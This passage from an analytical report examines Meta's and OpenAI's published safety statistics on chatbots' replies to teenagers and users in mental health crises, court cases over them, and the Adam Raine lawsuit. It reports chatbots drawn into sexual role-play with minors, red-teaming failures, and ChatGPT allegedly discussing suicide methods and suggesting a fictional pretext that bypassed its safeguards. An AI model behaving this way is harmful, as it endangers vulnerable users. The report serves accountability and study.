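The two answers are hard to reconcile. A rate of 0.02 percent means that one in 5,000 replies to real accounts of under-18s contained sexual content, which is rare but not hypothetical. Meta did not publish a breakdown by content or type of prompt, so it is unclear how many of these replies resembled the Journal's cases. Many may have been very different, since a frank answer to a question about puberty might also count as sexual content.

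An internal note quoted by the Journal also casts doubt on the claim about hours of effort. An employee wrote that there were several red-teaming examples in which "within a few prompts, the AI will violate its rules", even after the user said they were 13. The note suggests that these failures took minutes, but it does not show that ordinary teenagers often ran into them.

People of Color in Tech's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexually Explicit Conversations With Underage Users* (2025) described Meta's figure as an approximation and gave no method. Meta did not explain what it counted as sexual content, how many replies it examined, or whether people or a classifier judged them. If a classifier caught only half of the sexual replies and flagged nothing else, the true rate would be about 0.04 percent.

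Meta changed its products after the Journal shared its findings. If the 30-day period came after those changes, data from it would be weak evidence of how the version the Journal tested behaved. Meta also presumably relied on the ages in users' accounts, in which case it would have counted a 14-year-old who registered as an adult among the adults.

### Rare overall, common in some conversations

Even if the 0.02 percent figure is exactly right, it is compatible with a high rate of failure in the conversations that worried the Journal. Suppose that sexual replies to teenagers occur only in romantic conversations. Then:

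overall rate = share of replies that occur in romantic conversations × rate of sexual replies within them

Suppose also that one in 1,000 replies to teenagers occurs in a romantic conversation. A million replies would then include 1,000 from romantic conversations. At an overall rate of 0.02 percent, 200 of the million replies would be sexual, all of them in romantic conversations. The rate within those conversations would be 20 percent.

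The result depends heavily on the assumed share, which Meta has not published. The table shows the result for different shares, with the overall rate held at 0.02 percent.

| Share of replies in romantic conversations | Replies in romantic conversations, per million | Sexual replies, per million | Rate within romantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
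| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

The bottom row would favour Meta, because it would mean that the chatbots almost always stopped short of sex even when a teenager was flirting with them. But the share of romantic replies among teenagers could easily be far below one in 10. The Journal's report that people mostly used AI characters for "companionship", often with romantic overtones, might seem to support the bottom row, but it covered users of all ages and only AI characters. Meta's denominator also includes Meta AI's replies to teenagers who wanted help with an essay.

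The traffic rate and the total number of replies together show how much sexual content Meta's chatbots were sending to teenagers. But a parent who wants to know what will happen if their child starts flirting with the chatbot needs the rate within such conversations, which a well-designed test can estimate.

The traffic rate also changes when users' habits change. If romantic conversations rose from one in 1,000 replies to three in 1,000, the traffic rate would rise from 0.02 to 0.06 percent without any change in the chatbot, while the test rate on a fixed set of prompts would stay the same. Such a rise was realistic for Meta because Zuckerberg was promoting chatbots as companions.

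### The red-teaming results

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, accusing the company of misleading the public about the safety of its apps and failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. The evidence at the trial in February 2026 included internal Meta red-teaming results, dated 6 June 2025, for a chatbot product. The product failed 66.8 percent of tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6 percent on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8 percent on suicide and self-harm.

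Meta replied that, because of these tests, it had never launched the product. The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) also describes it as unreleased. Meta's reply is a good answer to the charge that it exposed children to this particular product, and canceling a launch because of red-teaming failures is a proper use of the tests.

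The answer does not cover the chatbots already available. In the note that the Journal quoted in April, an employee also described red-teaming failures, and the Journal found similar behaviour in products that 13-year-olds could use. Meta had therefore released at least one chatbot with such weaknesses, whatever it decided about the later one.

The 66.8 percent and 0.02 percent figures are not directly comparable, so they do not show that Meta understated its failures more than 3,000-fold. The 66.8 percent figure is a rate from tests of an unreleased product in June, while the 0.02 percent figure is a rate in traffic on released products in or before April. They also cover different categories. A test on child sexual exploitation might have a tester pose as an adult seeking sexualized material about children, and a failure there would not be a reply to a teenager. Meta's traffic figure leaves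 out suicide, self-harm, violence and hate.

The two figures could both be true of the same product and the same kind of reply if about one prompt in 3,300 were risky and no other prompts caused failures.

If the 66.8 percent failure rate is a simple share of tests, rounded to one decimal place, it must come from at least 184 tests (123 failures out of 184). With 184 independent tests, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, and a larger sample would make it smaller, so chance is unlikely to account for the high rate. The bigger uncertainty is how hard the testers tried, because a 66.8 percent failure rate on plainly worded requests would be much worse than the same rate on elaborate jailbreaks.

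Common Sense Media ran separate tests using accounts with teenagers' ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and Meta AI. Even when testers told the chatbot outright that they were harming themselves, it offered no crisis resources. Telling a chatbot about self-harm is ordinary use and involves no jailbreak. But like the Journal's example, this one does not show how often the failure would recur.

### What Meta's written policy allowed

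In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". This suggests that users did not have to manipulate the chatbots into such conversations.

The document set out which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report. The standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies, according to the document.

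The next sentence of the same rules, quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, made it unacceptable to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. The rules also prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's own standards therefore prohibited the sexual role-play in the Journal's tests, but not the romantic conversation that led up to it.

Meta's standards did not tell anyone to train the chatbots to refuse romance with a 13-year-old, so a romantic reply was no sign of a jailbreak. This considerably weakens the manipulation explanation, because manipulation could explain only the last step, from romance to sex. Even at that step, a chatbot that has already joined in a romantic scene is probably less likely to refuse than one that declined the scene at the start, because a language model tends to continue a story in the direction it is going.

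Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. A representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals rather than policy. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document.

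The passages may have been an error, since senior reviewers of a document that long may well have approved examples they had not read closely. But the company would still be responsible for a mistake in its training instructions, and the mistake would affect users who had not tried to manipulate the chatbot. It remains unclear how much these passages influenced the chatbots' training.

The policy also matters for the 0.02 percent figure, because these standards were apparently in force when Meta gave it. If Meta's reviewers or classifiers followed the standards, they would have accepted a romantic conversation with a 13-year-old, which many parents would have counted as a failure.

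The Journal's account of how the chatbots became less strict also points to default behaviour as a cause of harmful outputs. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was far less likely to do so than its rivals, but it was also more boring. According to people familiar with the episode, product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious, and Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. If this account is right, Meta's earlier chatbot had held up fairly well against deliberate attacks, and the company then chose to loosen it. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

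In a letter to Meta on 27 May 2025, which the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published, attorneys general's offices from 28 states asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play, and whether such role-play was still available to users under 18. They did not ask about the 0.02 percent figure. Their account of the chatbots' behaviour came from the Journal, so the letter does not corroborate the Journal's findings.

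### Internal messages and teenagers' access

In January 2026, shortly before the trial, internal messages from New Mexico's case became public. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported that the messages also showed him opposing "explicit" conversations with minors.

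Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". The state did choose which messages to file, and the employee was repeating what others had said about Zuckerberg's decision. The messages are still useful evidence on whether user manipulation explains harmful outputs, because they concern whether parents could switch the chatbots off, a product decision that no user's prompt affects. Nothing in the messages suggests that Zuckerberg wanted sexual conversations with children, and his reported opposition to explicit ones suggests otherwise.

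By then, Meta had begun restricting teenagers' access. After hearing from the Journal in early 2025, it made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing. In late August, two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to direct them to professional help. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) added that Meta was also restricting which characters minors could use.

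In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it worked on a version with parental controls. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) noted that the suspension coincided with the start of the New Mexico trial. In April Meta announced that parents would be able to see what their children were discussing with its AI.

These restrictions applied to all registered teenagers, whether or not they had tried to manipulate the chatbot. Meta may have imposed them out of caution or to limit bad publicity, so they aren't an admission of a wider problem. But they would be an odd remedy if the only problem were people who spent hours producing extreme cases. The restrictions work only if Meta knows a user's age. The Journal found that even after the first changes, Meta AI often allowed romantic role-play with users who merely said they were underage.

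### What the New Mexico court decided

On 24 March 2026, the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by making false or misleading statements and by taking unfair advantage of children's inexperience. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) described the jurors' checklist of allegations. The items it reported included the ban on users under 13, posts about teen suicide and the role of algorithms, but not chatbots. The state had relied on an undercover investigation in which agents posed as children on social media and recorded sexual solicitations.

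Jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The judge had told them to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The 75,000 is therefore an estimate of how many people were misled, and a rate of harmful chatbot replies cannot be calculated from it. The jurors also did not decide whether users had manipulated the chatbots or whether the 0.02 percent figure was accurate.

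The second phase, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury in May, dealt more directly with chatbots. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million, according to WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). This case is separate from the one over Facebook users' privacy in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

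In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge's brief finding on chatbots cites Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation, who testified that adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualized interactions. The word "misuse" resembles Meta's explanation, but the finding appears under a heading in which the judge blames Meta's own features for encouraging harmful contact between adults and children. The finding includes no failure rate and does not divide responsibility between users and the product.

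Biedscheid also found that Meta's reports on the "prevalence" of rule-breaking on its platforms did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, had testified that the reports measure Meta's "own ability to detect problems" rather than how common the problems are. Lubin's criticism concerned social media, but the 0.02 percent figure would have the same weakness if Meta counted only flagged replies.

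The New Mexico order requires Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss sexualized interactions with a child (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). The first requirement covers the romantic conversations that Meta's written standards had once allowed, and it applies however the conversation began. Meta said it would appeal. The new measures would protect only children in New Mexico, and Meta had no deadline for introducing them (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

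## OpenAI's estimates of mental health crises in ChatGPT conversations

Meta gave a rate of sexual replies to teenagers, but not the number of conversations in which such replies were likely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, instead estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week, but gave no figure for how often ChatGPT answered them badly.

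OpenAI did not blame users for these conversations. Someone who tells a chatbot that strangers are putting thoughts in his head is not trying to get past its safeguards. Some people do ask openly for methods of suicide, but OpenAI did not say how many, or how many of the harmful replies followed a jailbreak. Harmful replies here are those that "do not fully comply with desired behavior" under OpenAI's guidelines, which is broad enough to include a reply that leaves out a helpline as well as one that encourages suicide.

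### How OpenAI arrived at its figures

OpenAI described a five-step process in which it defined the possible harms, began to measure them, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, changed the model and the product, and then measured again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part.

The process depends on written guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. Each one describes the signs to look for in a conversation and what makes a reply good or bad. The mental health guide covers psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy), and milder signs such as an isolated delusion. A second guide covers suicide and self-harm. The third, on emotional reliance, tries to separate healthy use from an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

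OpenAI used the guides both to train the model and to grade it, so a model that had learned a mistaken guide perfectly would get a perfect score. Similarly, Meta's reviewers could have passed romantic conversations that Meta's standards allowed. The outside review makes a major mistake in OpenAI's guides less likely.

OpenAI used these guides to take three kinds of measurement. It ran automated detection on real conversations (production traffic), ran difficult test conversations before releasing a model, which it calls offline evaluations, and asked clinicians to grade replies. The figures that most news reports quoted came from the automated detection.

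| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. If someone hints that they see no reason to go on, their message could count towards the 0.05 percent of messages without the person counting towards the 0.15 percent of users. OpenAI did not publish the share of users who meet the broader definition used for messages, but it must be at least 0.15 percent and is probably higher.

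All six figures count signs of distress, mostly in what users wrote, so they would be the same even if ChatGPT had answered every one of these people perfectly. For the formula for shares of harm, OpenAI disclosed how common three kinds of risky conversation were, which Snap and Meta had not done, but it withheld the failure rate within them.

### Why a fall of 65 percent gives no rate

OpenAI reported only relative reductions in bad replies in real traffic. It estimated that, after its October update, replies that fell short of its guidelines were 65 percent less frequent in difficult mental health conversations and in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent less frequent in those involving emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the baseline as the version of GPT-5 it released on 15 August.

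A relative fall links two rates without fixing either of them:

new rate = starting rate × (1 − relative fall)

A 65 percent fall leaves the new rate at 35 percent of the starting rate, whatever that was. To show how much the result depends on the starting rate, the table applies three invented rates to the 0.05 percent of messages with signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI's researchers reported a volume of 18 billion messages a week for July 2025. That share comes to 9 million messages a week, and the table assumes one reply to each.

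| Starting failure rate (invented) | Rate after a 65% fall | Bad replies per week before | Bad replies per week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 90,000 | 31,500 |
| 10% | 3.5% | 900,000 | 315,000 |
| 50% | 17.5% | 4,500,000 | 1,575,000 |

All three rows are consistent with the figures OpenAI published about suicide in real ChatGPT conversations, though the last row is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the model may misbehave in "some rare cases". The company presumably has its own estimates of both rates, since it would normally need them to calculate the fall.

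A relative fall can be more reliable than the rates behind it. If the detection system catches only half of all bad replies, whichever model wrote them, both measured rates will be half the true ones, but the relative fall will be correct. False alarms, however, can distort the relative fall. If 100 of the 200 replies flagged before an update were harmless, and the update cut real failures from 100 to 20 while false alarms stayed the same, the flagged total would drop from 200 to 120. A true fall of 80 percent would look like one of 40 percent, so OpenAI's falls could be underestimates. But the same detection problems affect the shares of users in distress, which OpenAI published with a warning that they might change materially. It could have published the failure rates with the same warning.

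The choice of baseline also affects the size of the fall. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o, whose warm, flattering tone many users had grown attached to. After they protested, the company brought GPT-4o back and made GPT-5 more sycophantic, according to Tangermann in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. If the 15 August version already included that change, some of the later improvement may have come from undoing it.

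### The difficult tests

OpenAI published both the old and new scores for its offline tests. Each test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and an automated grader judged whether the replies complied with the guidelines. The table lists these scores alongside the falls in traffic and the clinicians' results. The fourth column is calculated from the scores.

| Subject | August GPT-5, compliant | October GPT-5, compliant | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in real traffic | Fall according to clinicians, against GPT-4o |
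|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | about 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | about 60% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | about 95% | about 80% | 42% |

The August model, then ChatGPT's default, scored 27 percent on the mental health test, failing almost three quarters of it. OpenAI said it had chosen the examples because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Like the results of Meta's red teaming, these rates apply to a test and do not show how often ChatGPT failed users with mental health problems.

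OpenAI's choice of examples probably also exaggerates the improvement. The company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement from the same day. Suppose two models each fail in 10 percent of all conversations, but their failures are unrelated. A test containing only the first model's failures would score the first model at 0 percent and the second at 90 percent, although neither is better. The mental health and emotional reliance tests, which the addendum marks as new, show the largest gains. That fits this explanation, but OpenAI may also have had the most room to improve in those areas.

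Traffic is a fairer measure here because nobody selected the conversations for having made the old model fail. The declines in traffic are still large, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

For self-harm, the addendum lists two scores instead of one, labelled "intent" and "instructions". The intent score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 and the instructions score from 0.805 to 0.890. Any average of the two earlier scores would be above the 77 percent that the main report gives for August, so the August figure must come from different conversations or a different way of scoring.

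### What the clinicians agreed on

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The falls of 65 to 80 percent were measured against the August GPT-5, so the clinicians' result neither confirms nor contradicts them. It is also a relative fall, so the share of replies the clinicians judged undesired remains unknown.

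Clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply, desirable or undesirable, 71 to 77 percent of the time. This sounds better than it is, since two people who judged at random would also agree fairly often. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, removes agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each clinician called half of the replies undesirable, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each called only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68 percent and kappa would be between about 0.09 and 0.28, which is poor. OpenAI called the reliability "fair" but did not publish the share of replies called undesirable, so outsiders cannot tell which range is closer.

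Disagreement among experts limits what any automated score can mean. A program that marks 92 percent of replies as compliant is applying one version of a standard that clinicians apply differently in about one case in four. Clinicians might disagree, for example, about one of the replies OpenAI itself presents as good. A user says he likes talking to AI more than to real people, and ChatGPT encourages him to value human company, then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* objected that this question invites a possibly dependent user to keep talking and to compliment the chatbot. A therapist might defend it as a way of learning what the user lacks elsewhere.

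### When false alarms outnumber real cases

The trade-off between precision and recall affects every figure from OpenAI's production traffic. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly violating or at risk, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. OpenAI wrote in its first footnote that it must accept some false positives to get useful recall, and compared the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

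OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of messages, or one in 10,000, show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000,000 messages, 100 of which are true cases. Suppose it flags 90 percent of the true cases (its recall) and correctly leaves alone 99.9 percent of the harmless messages (its specificity). These accuracy figures are hypothetical, because OpenAI has not published its own.

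| | True cases | Harmless messages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |

Of 1,090 flagged messages, 90 are true cases, so precision is about 8 percent. The raw rate of flagged messages is 0.109 percent, about eleven times the true rate. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless message in 1,000, but there are almost 10,000 harmless messages for every true case.

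If the error rates are known, one can work backwards to the true rate. The observed rate is the sum of the true cases that the classifier catches and the harmless messages that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

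With the figures above, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00009 ÷ 0.899, which gives the expected 0.01 percent.

Small errors in the assumed specificity can change the corrected rate greatly. If an analyst assumes 99.9 percent but the real value is 99.95 percent, the classifier flags about 500 harmless messages per million instead of 1,000, and the observed rate is about 0.059 percent. The formula then gives (0.00059 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ 0.899, or about −0.046 percent, which is impossible. An error in the other direction is harder to notice. If the real specificity is 99.85 percent, the formula gives about 0.066 percent, which looks plausible but is more than six times the true rate.

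To keep this source of error within a fifth of the true rate, the analyst would need to know the false alarm rate to within about 2 percent of its value. That would take nearly 12,000 confirmed false alarms, which would mean labeling about 12 million harmless messages. Having people read the flagged messages and discard the false alarms takes less labeling. In the example, they would read 1,090 messages, keep 90, and divide by the recall of 0.9 to get 100. Recall is then hard to estimate, because the ten missed cases are scattered among nearly a million unflagged messages.

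OpenAI did not say whether it used either method. Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed precisely how it identifies distress, but that the company said it could take a person's overall chat history into account. For example, if a user who had never mentioned science suddenly claimed a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, that might count as a possible sign of delusion. Using this context could improve accuracy, but it could also lead OpenAI to wrongly flag an excited amateur.

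If OpenAI's figure of 0.01 percent is the raw share of flagged messages, false alarms make up at most 0.01 percent of messages, so the classifier's specificity must be at least 99.99 percent. A classifier as weak as the one in the example could have produced that figure only if OpenAI had corrected the result or checked the flagged messages. Even with a specificity of 99.99 percent, most of the flags could be false.

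Automated graders have made this kind of mistake at OpenAI. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. The company found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing hateful material, and that fulfilling them did not break its policies.

### From messages to people

The share of users who show a sign of a mental health crisis in a given week is higher than the share of messages that do, because each user sends many messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reported that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 25.7 messages per user.

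If messages with signs of psychosis or mania were spread evenly at random, the share of users with at least one in a week would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^25.7 ≈ 0.26 percent

OpenAI's figure is 0.07 percent, about a quarter of that, so the messages must come from fewer people. Dividing the average number of such messages per user (25.7 × 0.01 percent) by the share of users affected (0.07 percent) gives about 3.7 messages per affected user. The same calculation gives about five for emotional attachment. For suicide it would give almost nine, but that result is meaningless because only the message figure includes implicit signs.

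These averages are rough. OpenAI rounded to two decimal places, so 0.01 percent could mean anything from 0.005 to 0.015 percent. Rounding alone therefore allows between about two and six messages per affected person. The usage study counted only messages that users sent, so the number per person would also change if OpenAI's October figures included ChatGPT's replies in the total.

A person who has several of these conversations is at greater risk of harm because ChatGPT has several chances to respond badly, and a chatbot that has accepted a delusion once is likely to keep accepting it.

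Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in October that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Wired used that figure to convert the shares into about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million who may have been too attached to the chatbot. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Wired first published a combined number for the last two groups, then revised the article to list them separately.

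OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users by February. If the percentage of users in each group had not changed, about 630,000 people would be in the first group and 1.35 million in each of the others. This is only a projection, because OpenAI did not publish new percentages.

Extending the figures beyond ChatGPT requires more assumptions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used the 0.15 percent figure to estimate the number of such conversations in the United States on all the main chatbots. With its inputs for late 2025 (850 million weekly ChatGPT users, 18 percent of them American), about 230,000 Americans a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had 60 percent of all chatbot use, and users elsewhere behaved the same way, the total would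 be about 380,000, including roughly 150,000 users of products that OpenAI had not measured. According to the paper, errors of this kind grew as ChatGPT's share of the market shrank.

It is also unclear whom OpenAI counted. The usage study left out people who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of model training, logged-out users, deleted conversations and banned accounts. OpenAI did not say whether it made the same exclusions for its October estimates. If it did, the figures would leave out most of the teenagers critics are most concerned about, as well as anyone who deleted a conversation because it was about suicide.

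None of these counts measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because many of the people counted would have been in distress without it. Platformer cited figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness showing that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness in a given year and that 12.6 percent of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. These yearly figures for one country cannot be compared directly with a weekly share of ChatGPT's users worldwide, but they make it unsurprising that more than a million people a week would mention suicide to a product this widely used.

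### Criticism and independent tests

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called the estimates a "great first step" in the *New York Times*, but criticised the company for publishing them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". Earlier rates could have helped show whether ChatGPT was contributing to the crises, which a single estimate cannot do. If signs of psychosis had become more common after an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, and less common after OpenAI reversed it, the product would be a likely contributor.

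Adler had earlier pointed out that companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively" on them, a remark Raicu quoted in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. OpenAI's choice of figures fits that description fairly well, since it published large improvements without the failure rates they started from. But OpenAI also published the number of users in crisis, which was hardly flattering and which it had no obligation to release.

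Wired objected that OpenAI had designed its own benchmarks and that better answers on them might not lead anyone to seek help sooner. The second objection is valid, but it applies equally to outside tests of what chatbots write.

Newer models mostly did better in those outside tests. A *New York Times* investigation, excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reported that a lab at MIT had found the new model significantly improved in conversations imitating mental health crises. The lab had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study, so it was not a complete outsider.

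In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, released a much larger evaluation. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Asking for help with a letter is ordinary by itself, and the danger comes from what the user wrote earlier.

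Chatbots can appear to perform worse in real conversations than in simulated ones, depending on whose conversations are studied. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat histories from people who reported being harmed. When these users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases. It would be a mistake to use this result to fill in the failure rate missing from OpenAI's report, because people whose conversations had gone well had little reason to take part in the study.

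### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) again reported improvements without giving the starting levels. In long simulated conversations, safe replies "improved by 50%" in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases of possible harm to others. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, the gains on the default model were 39 and 52 percent, respectively.

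We can learn slightly more from these percentages than from October's, because they describe a rise in successes rather than a fall in failures. A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so one that grew by half must have started at two thirds or lower. The earlier system therefore failed at least a third of the suicide and self-harm cases in long conversations. This rate again comes from test cases that OpenAI designed to be hard.

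Comparing OpenAI's scores over time is risky, even on an evaluation with the same name. GPT-5.5 scored 0.959 on the company's difficult self-harm prompts in April 2026 but 0.917 in July, so its failure rate roughly doubled, from 4.1 to 8.3 percent. OpenAI cautions that it retests models from recent versions and that its graders and data change, so the difference may not reflect any change that users would notice. The drop is larger than the July gap between GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.945.

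The closest figure to the missing rate appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that mental health replies breaking its policies would make up about 0.02 percent of conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.03 percent for GPT-5.5. For the forecast, OpenAI had the new model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results automatically. At the July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, 0.02 percent would be about 3.6 million replies a week, although the forecast covers the model alone and other safeguards might stop some of them.

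OpenAI described this fall as roughly 40 percent, which amounts to about one reply in 10,000. The October report did not give readers enough information to make this conversion. The evidence for the fall is modest. OpenAI checked each category with a test that gives a false alarm one time in ten when nothing has changed, and it did not adjust for the number of categories it checked. It also acknowledged that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, the problem described in its October footnote.

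In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.01 percent of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. In July, it estimated that two or three times that share of ChatGPT's replies broke its mental health policy. Bad replies to such messages can hardly outnumber the messages themselves, so dividing the July figure by the October ones would not give a failure rate for people in crisis. The July category may include milder signs such as isolated delusions, as OpenAI's mental health tests do, or the automatic labels may contain many false alarms. OpenAI has not published the definitions and error rates needed to tell which.

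## The death of Adam Raine and OpenAI's misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, two months before the company published its estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. OpenAI answered in November that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Both sides rely on his chat history and disagree mainly about who was responsible for what ChatGPT wrote.

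The harmful outputs in this case are replies that allegedly gave Adam information about suicide, encouraged him, or discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm and provide crisis resources, according to the parents' *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025). The allegations are unproven.

### The family's account

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness, and in December he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming. The family alleges that ChatGPT began discussing methods with him in January 2025. It sometimes added crisis resources but continued the discussion, even after he reported several attempts. The family also alleges that it advised him against confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note.

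The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* gives an account of how Adam got past the safeguards. On 21 March he asked ChatGPT a direct question about methods, and it answered. It then told him, unprompted, that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing and was there for him if his reasons were personal. It resisted his next question and gave crisis resources. Adam replied that he was building a character, and ChatGPT answered. The family's lawyers argue that the chatbot "taught Adam how to circumvent its safety protocols".

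If this account is right, ChatGPT had been answering Adam's plain questions for weeks before he mentioned a character. He also gave no fictional purpose in the messages quoted from his last night. ChatGPT told him that it knew what he was asking, and continued. The pretext would explain only a small part of the harmful replies, and most of the rest would have followed openly harmful requests. But the family's lawyers chose which exchanges to quote, and the full history may contain more pretexts.

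### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

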